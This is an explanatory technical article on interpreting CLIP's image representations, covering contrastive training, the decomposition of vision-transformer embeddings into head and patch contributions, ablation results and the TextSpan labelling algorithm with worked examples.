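# Decomposing CLIP's image representations into components that text can describe

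## What CLIP computes and what the methods start from

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. They are trained so that the vector for a photograph of a dog is usually more similar to the vector for "a photo of a dog" than to the one for "a photo of a truck". Other systems use the image vector for classification, search, segmentation and image generation.

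An image's vector is a list of several hundred numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own. But texts have vectors in the same space, so researchers have tried to explain an image's vector in words. Some split the vector into pieces and look for texts that match each piece. Others rewrite the whole vector as a short weighted list of words.

### Training on images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow. They then switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption, which made training about four times more efficient than with a simple word-predicting baseline.

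Each network, or encoder, ends in a linear projection into the shared space. The result is the CLIP embedding of the image or text. The similarity of an image $I$ and a text $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and for vectors of length one it is simply their dot product. Each training batch held 32,768 pairs. Training pushes up the cosines of the $N$ true pairs in a batch and pushes down those of the $N^2-N$ false ones. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the length-one embeddings of the $i$-th image and caption, the loss for matching images to captions is

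$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

A symmetric term matches captions to images, and the full loss averages the two terms. The loss is called "contrastive" because it rewards true pairs only relative to false ones. The temperature $\tau$ is also learned during training, and Radford and colleagues capped the scaling $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, a caption with cosine 0.30 beats one with cosine 0.28 by odds of $e^{2}$, or about 7 to 1, so small differences in cosine can decide the model's output.

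### Zero-shot classification

The trained encoders can classify images without further training. A user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {class}", embeds the resulting sentences, and picks the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older image classifier, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

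CLIP's accuracy depends on how the text is worded. Captions on the web are rarely single words, and a bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. Putting the class name in a template sentence raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. Wording therefore also matters when CLIP's text embeddings are used as labels.

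CLIP was also weak at some tasks, such as counting objects, classifying satellite images and judging the distance to the nearest car. The text encoder will produce a vector for "four people" whether or not the image encoder can count, so the existence of a text embedding is no evidence that the image encoder represents what the text describes.

Zero-shot classification is a linear operation on the image embedding, since the score for each class is a dot product with a fixed vector (up to scaling). This makes it a convenient test for interpretability work. A researcher can replace the embedding with a simplified version, classify the same images, and measure how much accuracy remains. The test only detects the loss of information that helps separate the chosen classes.

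### Inside the image encoder

Several of CLIP's image encoders are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The encoder cuts the image into square patches and maps each one linearly to a vector, called a token. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 14-by-14-pixel patches gives 256 tokens. The encoder adds a vector for the patch's position to each token and puts one extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token starts out the same for every image, and its final state becomes the image embedding.

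The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (a small two-layer network). An attention block contains several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over all the tokens, which sum to one, and returns a weighted sum of linearly transformed tokens. At the class token, head $h$ in layer $l$ produces

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

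where $z_i^{l-1}$ is token $i$ on entry to the layer, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ its attention weight, $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ a fixed matrix belonging to the head, and $N$ now the number of patches.

The MLP block processes each token separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the token's entries, passes the sum through GELU, a nonlinear function, and multiplies a fixed output vector by the result. Only attention moves information between tokens, so any information the class token has about a patch must have come through an attention head.

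Both blocks add their output to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the original token plus the outputs of all layers so far. They also show that the heads within an attention block contribute independently, as separate terms in a sum. If the class token starts at (1, 0), a head adds (0, 2) and a neuron adds (1, 1), the stream holds (2, 3). After the last layer, a matrix $P$ projects the class token into the shared space:

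$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,\mathrm{ViT}(I)$$

This formula leaves out a normalization step that rescales the token just before the projection, using statistics of the token's own entries. An exact split of the embedding has to account for that step.

Model names give the size and the patch width, so ViT-L/14 is the "Large" model with patches 14 pixels wide. Dosovitskiy and colleagues list the model sizes, which show how many parts there are to explain.

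| Size | Layers | Token width | Heads per layer | Neurons per layer | Heads in all | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (B) | 12 | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | 144 | 36,864 |
| Large (L) | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 4,096 | 384 | 98,304 |
| Huge (H) | 32 | 1,280 | 16 | 5,120 | 512 | 163,840 |

A person could read the labels for a few hundred heads in an afternoon, but neurons require an automatic procedure and a way to summarize its results.

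### Scoring a part of the embedding against a text

Suppose an image embedding is a sum of parts, $z=c_1+\dots+c_n$, and $t$ is the embedding of some text. Then

$$\langle t,z\rangle=\langle t,c_1\rangle+\dots+\langle t,c_n\rangle$$

Let $t=(1,0)$ be the text embedding for "dog", and let an image representation be the sum of two parts, (0.5, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.6). Its dot product with $t$ is 0.4, of which the first part contributes 0.5 and the second −0.1. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) treats the dot product between a head's contribution and a text embedding as a measure of how well the text describes the head's output. The whole field relies on this step. It lets the embedding of a word or sentence serve as a labeled direction in the space, called a text direction.

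The sum is exact, but interpreting each term as meaningful is an assumption that needs testing. The training loss compares finished image embeddings with finished text embeddings, so it doesn't require a single head's output to align with the words that describe it. A component can also have large dot products with many texts simply because its vector is long or points in a direction that all text embeddings share. Even without these problems, a high score for "grass" may come from something that often appears with grass in photographs, such as cows.

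### Tools for summarizing and removing parts

A head produces a different vector for every image, so describing the head means summarizing a set of points. Principal component analysis does this by finding new uncorrelated variables that "successively maximize variance" (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). The first principal component is the direction in which the centred points spread out most, and the second is the direction at right angles to the first in which they spread out most. For the points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the first component is the horizontal axis.

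Explained variance is the share of the total spread that a chosen direction, or set of directions, captures. In the same example, the squared distances from the centre add up to 20 and the horizontal axis accounts for 18, so it explains 90%. The same calculation works for directions that aren't principal components, such as (0.6, 0.8), which explains about 39%. Researchers can therefore measure how much of a head's variation a given text direction covers. A direction with large variance can still be irrelevant to the model's decisions, and an intervention is needed to find out whether it is.

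The usual form of ablation is mean ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over a dataset. If a head adds (2, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0) to three images, after ablation it adds (4, 0) to each. A fall in accuracy indicates that the differences between images mattered. Setting the contribution to zero would be simpler, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation removes what varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant. A head that adds the same vector to every image would therefore appear useless, even if the model needs that vector. The result also depends on which images are included in the average.

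Sparse coding represents a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. With entries $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,1)$ and $c=(0.6,0.8)$, the vector $(1.2, 1.6)$ equals both $1.2a+1.6b$ and $2c$, and $2c$ is sparser because it uses only one entry. When the dictionary consists of text embeddings of words, the result is a short list of words with weights. Finding the best list by brute force is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 15,000 words has more than $10^{35}$ subsets of ten.

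Orthogonal matching pursuit is a shortcut, and *Tight Recovery Guarantees for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit Under Gaussian Noise* (2019) counts it among the simplest and fastest. At each step it picks the entry with the largest dot product (in absolute value) with the part of the vector not yet explained, then refits the weights of all entries picked so far. For the vector (3, 1) and a dictionary holding only $a$ and $c$, it first picks $a$ with weight 3, which leaves (0, 1). It then picks $c$, and the refit gives $2.25a+1.25c$. The procedure never removes an entry it has picked, even if an early pick was misleading.

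### The modality gap

All of this would be simpler if images and texts were mixed together in CLIP's space. They are not. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions and found the two kinds of embedding in completely separate regions. They defined the modality gap as the difference between the two centres:

$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

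In CLIP, the modality gap had a length of 0.82, on a sphere where points can be at most 2 apart. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that CLIP-style models still often show a pronounced gap.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues found that a network with random weights already maps its inputs to a narrow cone, that two encoders start in two different cones, and that the contrastive loss then keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a simulation that removes the different starting cones and several other suspected causes. A gap remained after training, which points to the contrastive training itself as the cause. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other explanations, including too little training and training data in which images and captions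 carry unequal amounts of information. The same survey notes that closing the gap after training can make the model worse at its tasks.

The gap affects which texts score highest for an image. An image embedding $x$ is the average image embedding $m$ plus a remainder $x-m$, so its score for a text $t$ is $\langle t,m\rangle+\langle t,x-m\rangle$. The first term is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect how one text ranks images. But it varies between texts, so a word can score highest for an image because it matches the average image. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, subtract the averages before matching images to words.

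### What the descriptions are for

Descriptions of CLIP's embeddings have at least three uses, with different requirements. Auditing a dataset or model means finding out which concepts it contains, including unwelcome ones, so a description that leaves concepts out is a serious failure. Editing means removing a cue, such as the background behind a bird, so the labelled part must actually carry that cue to the output. For image search, a label only needs to rank images sensibly by colour or texture, and it can miss much of what the part encodes.

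The methods fall into three families. Gandelsman and colleagues label attention heads with text and trace the embedding back to image patches. A follow-up, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024), labels individual neurons, which affect the embedding mostly through later attention layers. Both approaches examine the network's internals and use the structure of the vision transformer. Bhalla and colleagues produce word lists for whole embeddings. Their method needs only the embeddings, so it also applies to CLIP models with other kinds of image encoder, but it cannot show which part of the network contributed a concept.

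## Splitting the image vector into contributions from layers, heads and patches

To get parts of an image embedding that can be labeled, Gandelsman and colleagues rewrote the vision transformer's computation as a sum of vectors that add up to the embedding, without training anything. Most of the vectors correspond to a single attention head in one layer and one position in the image. They all lie in the space CLIP shares between images and text, so each can be compared with any text embedding by a dot product.

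### From the residual stream to a sum over layers

Write $Z^l$ for the tokens after layer $l$, and MSA (multi-head self-attention) for an attention block. Each layer adds to the residual stream twice:

$$\hat{Z}^l=\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})+Z^{l-1},\qquad Z^l=\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)+\hat{Z}^l$$

Putting the left equation into the right one gives

$$Z^l=Z^{l-1}+\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})+\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)$$

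The same equation holds for $Z^{l-1}$, then for $Z^{l-2}$, and so on back to $Z^0$, the tokens that enter the first layer. After $L$ layers the stream therefore holds the initial tokens plus the output of every block. Only the class token becomes the embedding, so the derivation keeps its column alone, marked "cls". The projection $P$ is linear, and projecting a sum is the same as projecting each term and then adding:

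$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P[Z^0]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)]_{\text{cls}}$$

For ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers, the image vector is a sum of 49 vectors: one from the initial class token, 24 from attention blocks and 24 from MLP blocks. Each block's vector is its direct effect, which is what it adds to the output, excluding its influence on later layers.

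The sum holds even though the blocks are nonlinear, because each term is the block's actual output for this particular image. But the terms are not independent, because changing an early block's output would change the input to later blocks, and therefore their terms too.

### From layers to heads and patches

The attention terms split further. The usual implementation of an attention block stacks the results of its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by an output matrix. As Elhage and colleagues point out, cutting the matrix into one piece per head gives the same product as a sum. With two heads:

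$$\begin{bmatrix}W_O^{1} & W_O^{2}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}r^{1}\\ r^{2}\end{bmatrix}=W_O^{1}r^{1}+W_O^{2}r^{2}$$

Each head's output at the class token is in turn a weighted sum over tokens. Every attention term is therefore a double sum, over heads and over tokens, and $P$ can act on each piece separately:

$$c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

This is the contribution of token $i$ through head $h$ of layer $l$. The matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the same for every image, but the attention weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ varies. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) uses an apple as an example. The attention weights determine that information moves from the apple's patch to the class token, and $W_{VO}$ determines what that information is, such as redness.

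ViT-L/14 has 384 heads and 257 tokens (256 patches and the class token), which makes 98,688 of these vectors for every image, each with 768 entries. Researchers add them up along the dimensions they don't need. Summing over tokens gives the head contribution, and summing over layers and heads gives the contribution of one position in the image:

$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}=\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{\text{token}}^{i}=\sum_{l,h}c_{i,l,h}$$

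Suppose a tiny model has two heads, A and B, and an image has two patches. Taking the dot product of each of the four vectors with the text embedding for "dog" might give these scores:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Head total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Head B | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Patch total | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Head A and patch 1 each account for most of the "dog" score. The head totals and the patch totals both add up to 0.14 because they are sums of the same four numbers. A head that scored +0.10 on one patch and −0.10 on the other would look inactive, because its total would be zero. Plotting the patch totals over the image gives a heatmap for the word "dog".

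The 0.14 covers only the attention terms. If the MLPs and the initial class token added another 0.05, the full dot product with "dog" would be 0.19, but the extra 0.05 would not belong to any patch. Gandelsman and colleagues write the embedding as the sum of its token contributions, on the grounds that the remaining terms hardly affect accuracy. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the remaining terms with their averages and spreads the result equally over the patches.

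*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) points out that the index $i$ in a "patch contribution" refers to a position in the input to layer $l$, not to a piece of the original image. By layer 22, the token at a dog's ear has passed through 21 attention blocks and may hold information from the grass beside it. If a late head copies that information to the class token, the split attributes it to the ear.

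The split requires only that the components' outputs add up to the image vector. The same 2024 paper automates it for other vision transformers, and *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) applies it to the attention layer at the end of CLIP's convolutional image encoders. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) still uses it for a CLIP transformer, starting from the same sum over the 384 heads of ViT-L/14.

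### Layer normalization

The derivation so far has left out layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a token using the mean and standard deviation of the token's own entries. CLIP's vision transformer applies it to the input of every attention and MLP block. This doesn't change the sum, because the sum uses only the blocks' outputs. In the formula for $c_{i,l,h}$, the normalized token replaces $z_i^{l-1}$.

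Many versions of CLIP also normalize the final class token just before the projection, and this step does affect the split. With $x$ for the final class token, Gandelsman and colleagues rewrite it as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma*\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta=\left[\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\right]*x-\left[\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}-\beta\right]$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $*$ multiplies entry by entry. Gandelsman and colleagues run the model on the image and record $\mu$ and $\sigma$. They merge the first bracket into $P$ and divide the second equally among all the $c_{i,l,h}$. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ fixed, the normalization is a linear map plus an offset, so the parts add up exactly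 to the embedding the model computed for that image.

Dividing the offset equally is a convention. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one could instead subtract each part's own mean from it and get the same total from slightly different parts. Only the $\beta$ piece of the offset is independent of the image, although Peng and colleagues describe the whole offset that way. The other piece contains $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which come from the image's class token.

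The contributions add up exactly to the image vector, but subtracting one doesn't give the vector that results from removing that part before the final normalization. Suppose the final class token is the sum of $a=(3,-3,3,-3)$ and $b=(4,4,-4,-4)$. The total, $(7,1,-1,-7)$, has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so normalization divides both parts by 5 (taking $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$). If $a/5$ then contributes 0.03 to the dot product with "dog" and $b/5$ contributes 0.12, the total score is 0.15. Subtracting $a$'s contribution leaves 0.12. But if $a$ is removed before normalization, the remaining token $b$ has a standard deviation of 4, so the score is $0.12\times 5/4=0.15$, the same as with $a$ included.

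Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the general formula. If a score $s$ includes a direct effect that changes by $\Delta d$, and the normalization scale goes from $S$ to $S'$, then

$$\Delta s=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)s+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

In the example, this is $0.25\times0.15-1.25\times0.03=0$. Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair, in which the rest of a network makes up for a missing part. They attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects to the normalization scale alone. For one late head of a small language model, replacing its output with the average raised the other scores in this way on 98.75% of the tokens where the head had mattered most.

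The resulting error can be large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied every attention head of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on 1,000 text sequences. They compared the head's contribution to the score of the correct next word, with the scale held fixed, to the change in that score when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the normalization. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. The difference was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalization. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) found a milder discrepancy for a few neurons in GPT-2 Small, where scores read straight from the neurons' outputs differed from measured direct effects only in magnitude.

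These figures probably overstate the problem for CLIP. A language model turns its scores into probabilities, which depend on the scores' scale. CLIP compares embeddings by cosine, which doesn't change when the whole embedding is scaled. In the example above, $b/5$ and $b/4$ have the same cosine with every text. A change in $\sigma$ can therefore alter a zero-shot decision only through the learned offset $\beta$, which does not scale with the rest of the embedding. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that act mainly by changing the final scale, so measuring their direct effects misses most of their influence. In CLIP, the cosine would cancel much of such a neuron's influence.

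### Which parts matter directly

Gandelsman and colleagues next measured which terms of the sum contain the information needed for classification. They used three OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs. They replaced chosen terms with their averages over ImageNet's validation images, a method called mean ablation, then summed the terms again and classified the same images with the new embeddings. Later layers were not recomputed after the change, so the experiment measures only direct effects.

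The table gives zero-shot ImageNet accuracy in percent. "Self-attention" here means the terms $c_{0,l,h}$, in which a head passes information from the class token back to the class token.

| Model | Intact | MLPs averaged | Class token's self-attention averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

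Averaging the direct effects of all the MLPs at once lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 points. Averaging the class token's attention to itself lowered it by about one point. In ViT-B/16, accuracy was slightly higher after averaging both than after averaging the MLPs alone, so differences of a few tenths of a point in this table mean little.

Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the attention terms in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on upwards. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, and then it fell steeply. In ViT-L/14, those four layers contain 64 of the 384 heads. In a further test on this model, they kept only these 64 heads, averaged everything else, and reduced each head's output to what 60 text directions could express. Accuracy was still 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. This is why the work on labelling heads concentrates on so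 few of them.

Peng and colleagues repeated the ablations in 2025 on four OpenCLIP models, replacing terms with their averages over a batch of images. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points. Replacing all the attention terms reduced it to 0.18% in the smallest model and 0.03% in the largest, where random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Nearly all the information that distinguishes the classes therefore enters the embedding through attention.

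They also report a loss of 0.3 to 0.7 points from averaging the initial class token, which is puzzling because that token is the same for every image, so its average is the token itself. The loss could come from the final normalization, which scales the token differently for each image, or the experiment may have averaged something else, such as the self-attention terms in the table above.

In their 2024 paper on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues describe the direct effects of the MLPs as close to constant, which explains why averages can replace them with little loss of accuracy. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across images, so the ablations show that the MLPs' direct effects contribute little to distinguishing ImageNet classes. They don't show that the embedding would be the same without those effects.

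### Why the MLPs still matter

Peng and colleagues conclude from their ablations that the MLPs mainly normalize and rescale features and add no new semantic content. But the experiment can't support this, because of where the split places the MLPs' work. The token $z_i^{l-1}$ inside each $c_{i,l,h}$ is itself a running total:

$$z_i^{l-1}=z_i^{0}+\sum_{l'<l}[\mathrm{MSA}^{l'}(Z^{l'-1})]_i+\sum_{l'<l}[\mathrm{MLP}^{l'}(\hat{Z}^{l'})]_i$$

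A late head's contribution from a patch includes the output of every earlier MLP at that patch's position, multiplied by the head's weights. Suppose an MLP in layer 18 combines the edges and colours in a patch into something like "feathers", and a head in layer 22 copies the result to the class token. The split assigns that result entirely to the head. Averaging the MLP's direct effect doesn't change it, because the MLP's own term covers only what the MLP added to the class token.

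MLPs also affect the embedding indirectly, through later attention heads. In their neuron paper, Gandelsman and colleagues tested this in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 by replacing the contributions that the MLP neurons in layer 9 make through those heads with their average. ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. By comparison, a LAION-trained model of the same size starts at 65.63% in Peng and colleagues' tests and loses about one point when the direct effects of all its MLPs are removed. The indirect effects were strongest for the MLPs in layers 8 to 10, while the attention layers with the largest direct effects were layers 9 to 11. The late heads pass on information that the MLPs just before them helped compute.

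Gandelsman and colleagues also altered the same layer in the running model and let everything after it recompute, which measures the indirect effect. Accuracy then fell only to 52.3%. They attribute the smaller loss to self-repair in the later layers. A layer's importance therefore depends on which effect a researcher measures, and here the estimates range from almost nothing to more than half of the model's accuracy.

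The patch contributions also don't show how one patch influences the attention given to another. The formula for $c_{i,l,h}$ takes $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ as given, but the model computes these weights from tokens that earlier layers have shaped. If water in the background makes a head put more weight on a bird's beak, the contribution is assigned to the beak's patch and none of it to the water. Deleting the water's patch contributions would therefore leave this background influence in place. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which applies similar sums to language models, uses such scores only to rank heads. It measures the effect of changing the chosen heads in a separate, full run of the model.

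## Labelling an attention head with text directions

Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan to label the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. It takes one head's contributions to the representations of many images, along with a fixed list of candidate texts called the description pool, and returns a short list of texts whose directions account for much of the variation in those contributions. For head 1 of layer 22 (layers and heads count from zero), the first five texts are "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval", "Rectangular object" and "A sphere".

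### What the search tries to maximize

Let $c_1,\dots,c_K$ be one head's contributions to $K$ images, and $c_{\text{avg}}$ their mean. For a set of texts $\mathcal{T}$, let $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keep the part of a vector that some weighted sum of the texts' embeddings can reproduce. The variance that the set explains is

$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal{T})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k-c_{\text{avg}})\rVert^2$$

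The aim is to find the $m$ texts that make this as large as possible. If any direction were allowed, principal component analysis would give the answer. When the directions must come from a list of texts, no formula gives the best set, and a pool of 3,498 texts contains about $4\times10^{15}$ sets of five. TextSpan therefore searches greedily, picking one text at a time and never removing one it has picked.

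Only differences between images count towards the total, so a text that matches all of a head's outputs equally well adds nothing to it, however high its score. This removes part of the problem caused by the modality gap, because a match with the head's average output no longer counts.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on $K$ images and record the head's contribution to each.
2. Embed the candidate texts and project them onto the span of those contributions, which discards whatever the head cannot produce.
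3. Take the dot product of every text vector with every contribution, and pick the text whose dot products vary most across the images.
4. Subtract from every contribution its component along the chosen text vector. Do the same to every text vector.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list has $m$ texts.

With $r^*$ for the chosen text vector, step 4 replaces each contribution $c_k$ by

$$c_k-\frac{\langle c_k,r^*\rangle}{\lVert r^*\rVert^2}\,r^*$$

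and treats the text vectors in the same way. The subtracted pieces add up to an approximation of the head's output, which later tests can put in place of the original.

Suppose a head's contributions to four images are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the pool holds "red", "striped" and "scarlet". The dot products with "red" are 2, −2, 0 and 0, so their variance is $(4+4)/4=2$.

| Text | Vector in round 1 | Variance | Vector in round 2 | Variance |
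|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| striped | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| scarlet | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.46 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |

The method picks "red" in the first round, which explains 2 of the total variance of 2.5, or 80%. The subtraction leaves the contributions (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the method picks "striped" in the second round. "Scarlet" was a close second in the first round, but most of its vector pointed the same way as "red", so the subtraction removed most of it.

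### Why near-synonyms fall behind

TextSpan ranks texts by $\mathrm{Var}(\langle r,c\rangle)$, where $r$ is what remains of a text vector, and doesn't rescale $r$ to the vector's original length. But adding the text would raise the explained variance by $\mathrm{Var}(\langle r,c\rangle)/\lVert r\rVert^2$. *eOMP* (2015), a sparse coding paper, describes a variant of orthogonal matching pursuit that does rescale the remaining vectors, and proves that each pick then removes as much of the remaining signal as possible. With rescaling, "scarlet" would become (0, 1) in round two and tie with "striped".

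TextSpan's rule is useful for labelling because a text that has lost most of its vector to earlier picks is a poor name for the head's remaining variation. But the rule can also reduce the variance explained. Suppose the pool lacked "striped", and the head also varied along a third axis, with variance 0.3, that matched the word "glossy". TextSpan would pick "glossy", with a score of 0.3, over "scarlet", with a score of 0.18, even though the leftover direction of "scarlet" would explain more variance (0.5).

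TextSpan closely resembles simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an older signal-processing method that approximates many vectors at once with one shared set of dictionary entries. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) prove in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* that the two methods differ in only two ways. TextSpan first projects the texts into the head's output space, and it ranks them by variance, whereas the older method uses the sum of absolute dot products.

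The proof also shows that subtracting the chosen direction from the other texts in step 4 doesn't affect the next round's scores, because the remaining contributions are already at right angles to that direction. For example, the full vector for "scarlet" and its leftover (0, 0.6) both have a dot product of 0.6 with (0, 1). The subtraction matters only if "scarlet" is chosen in a later round, when it keeps the algorithm from removing "red" again.

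The ranking rule can change the labels. In the example, the absolute dot products add up to 4 for "red" and 4.4 for "scarlet", so the older rule would pick "scarlet" first. Variance squares the dot products, which gives more weight to the images with the strongest response.

Greedy search has some theoretical backing. *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011) derives approximation guarantees for orthogonal matching pursuit on a single target, but the guarantees weaken when the candidates are strongly correlated, as sentences about similar scenes tend to be. *Revisiting Matching Pursuit* (2023) points out that a new pick may overlap with the span of earlier ones, which often keeps the method from finding the best representation.

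### How the labels relate to principal components

Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, describes the approach as "akin to performing PCA, but over a discrete set of vectors". To test how far this comparison holds, Basile and colleagues took the first principal component of each of the 64 late heads, described it with five texts using ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit, and compared these with TextSpan's five texts for the whole head.

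Agreement between the two sets varied widely across heads. For head 8 of layer 22, where TextSpan returns five sentences about letters of the alphabet, the two sets were more similar to each other than TextSpan's set was to the whole pool, by almost five standard deviations. For head 8 of layer 20, the two sets differed substantially. The second principal component of head 8 of layer 22 gave a more mixed list, which included the letters G and J as well as "Photo taken in Monument Valley" and "A labyrinth".

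Using 80,000 ImageNet images, they also found that the first component explains only about 10% of a late-layer head's variance on average. No text direction can explain more than the first component, so five directions can explain at most five times as much. The five labels per head that Gandelsman and colleagues print in their tables therefore explain, on average, at most about half of a late-layer head's variance.

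### Choosing the images, the number of texts and the pool

The variation to be explained depends on the images. Without any strongly coloured images, the example would have only the contributions (0, 1) and (0, −1), and "red" would have a variance of zero. This is why Gentile and colleagues object that TextSpan needs a large image set and that its labels inherit the set's biases.

Maiorca's thesis provides evidence that a head's principal components depend on the images used to compute them. It compares each head's components on ImageNet with those on 13 other image sets, from street signs to random noise. Early heads had nearly the same components on every set, but the similarity fell with depth and was lowest in the layers that researchers label. Head 11 of layer 22, which responds to shades of grey, had very different components on ImageNet and on a collection of greyscale sketches of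 the same classes. A larger sample of ImageNet photographs would not remove this dependence.

Increasing the number of texts per head, $m$, improves coverage but makes the description harder to read. Gandelsman and colleagues tried values from 10 to 60 in steps of 10. They also compared four pools of texts. For each pool, they replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto the chosen texts, mean-ablated everything else, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

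| Pool | Size | Origin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sentences | 3,498 | ChatGPT, asked for generic image characteristics | 72.77% with 60 texts per head |
| Common words | 3,498 | The most frequent English words in a Google corpus | Below the general sentences at every $m$ |
| Class-specific sentences | 28,767 | ChatGPT, asked for 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class | Above the general sentences at small $m$, similar at 60 |
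| Random vectors | 3,498 | Draws from a Gaussian distribution | Below the general sentences at every $m$ |

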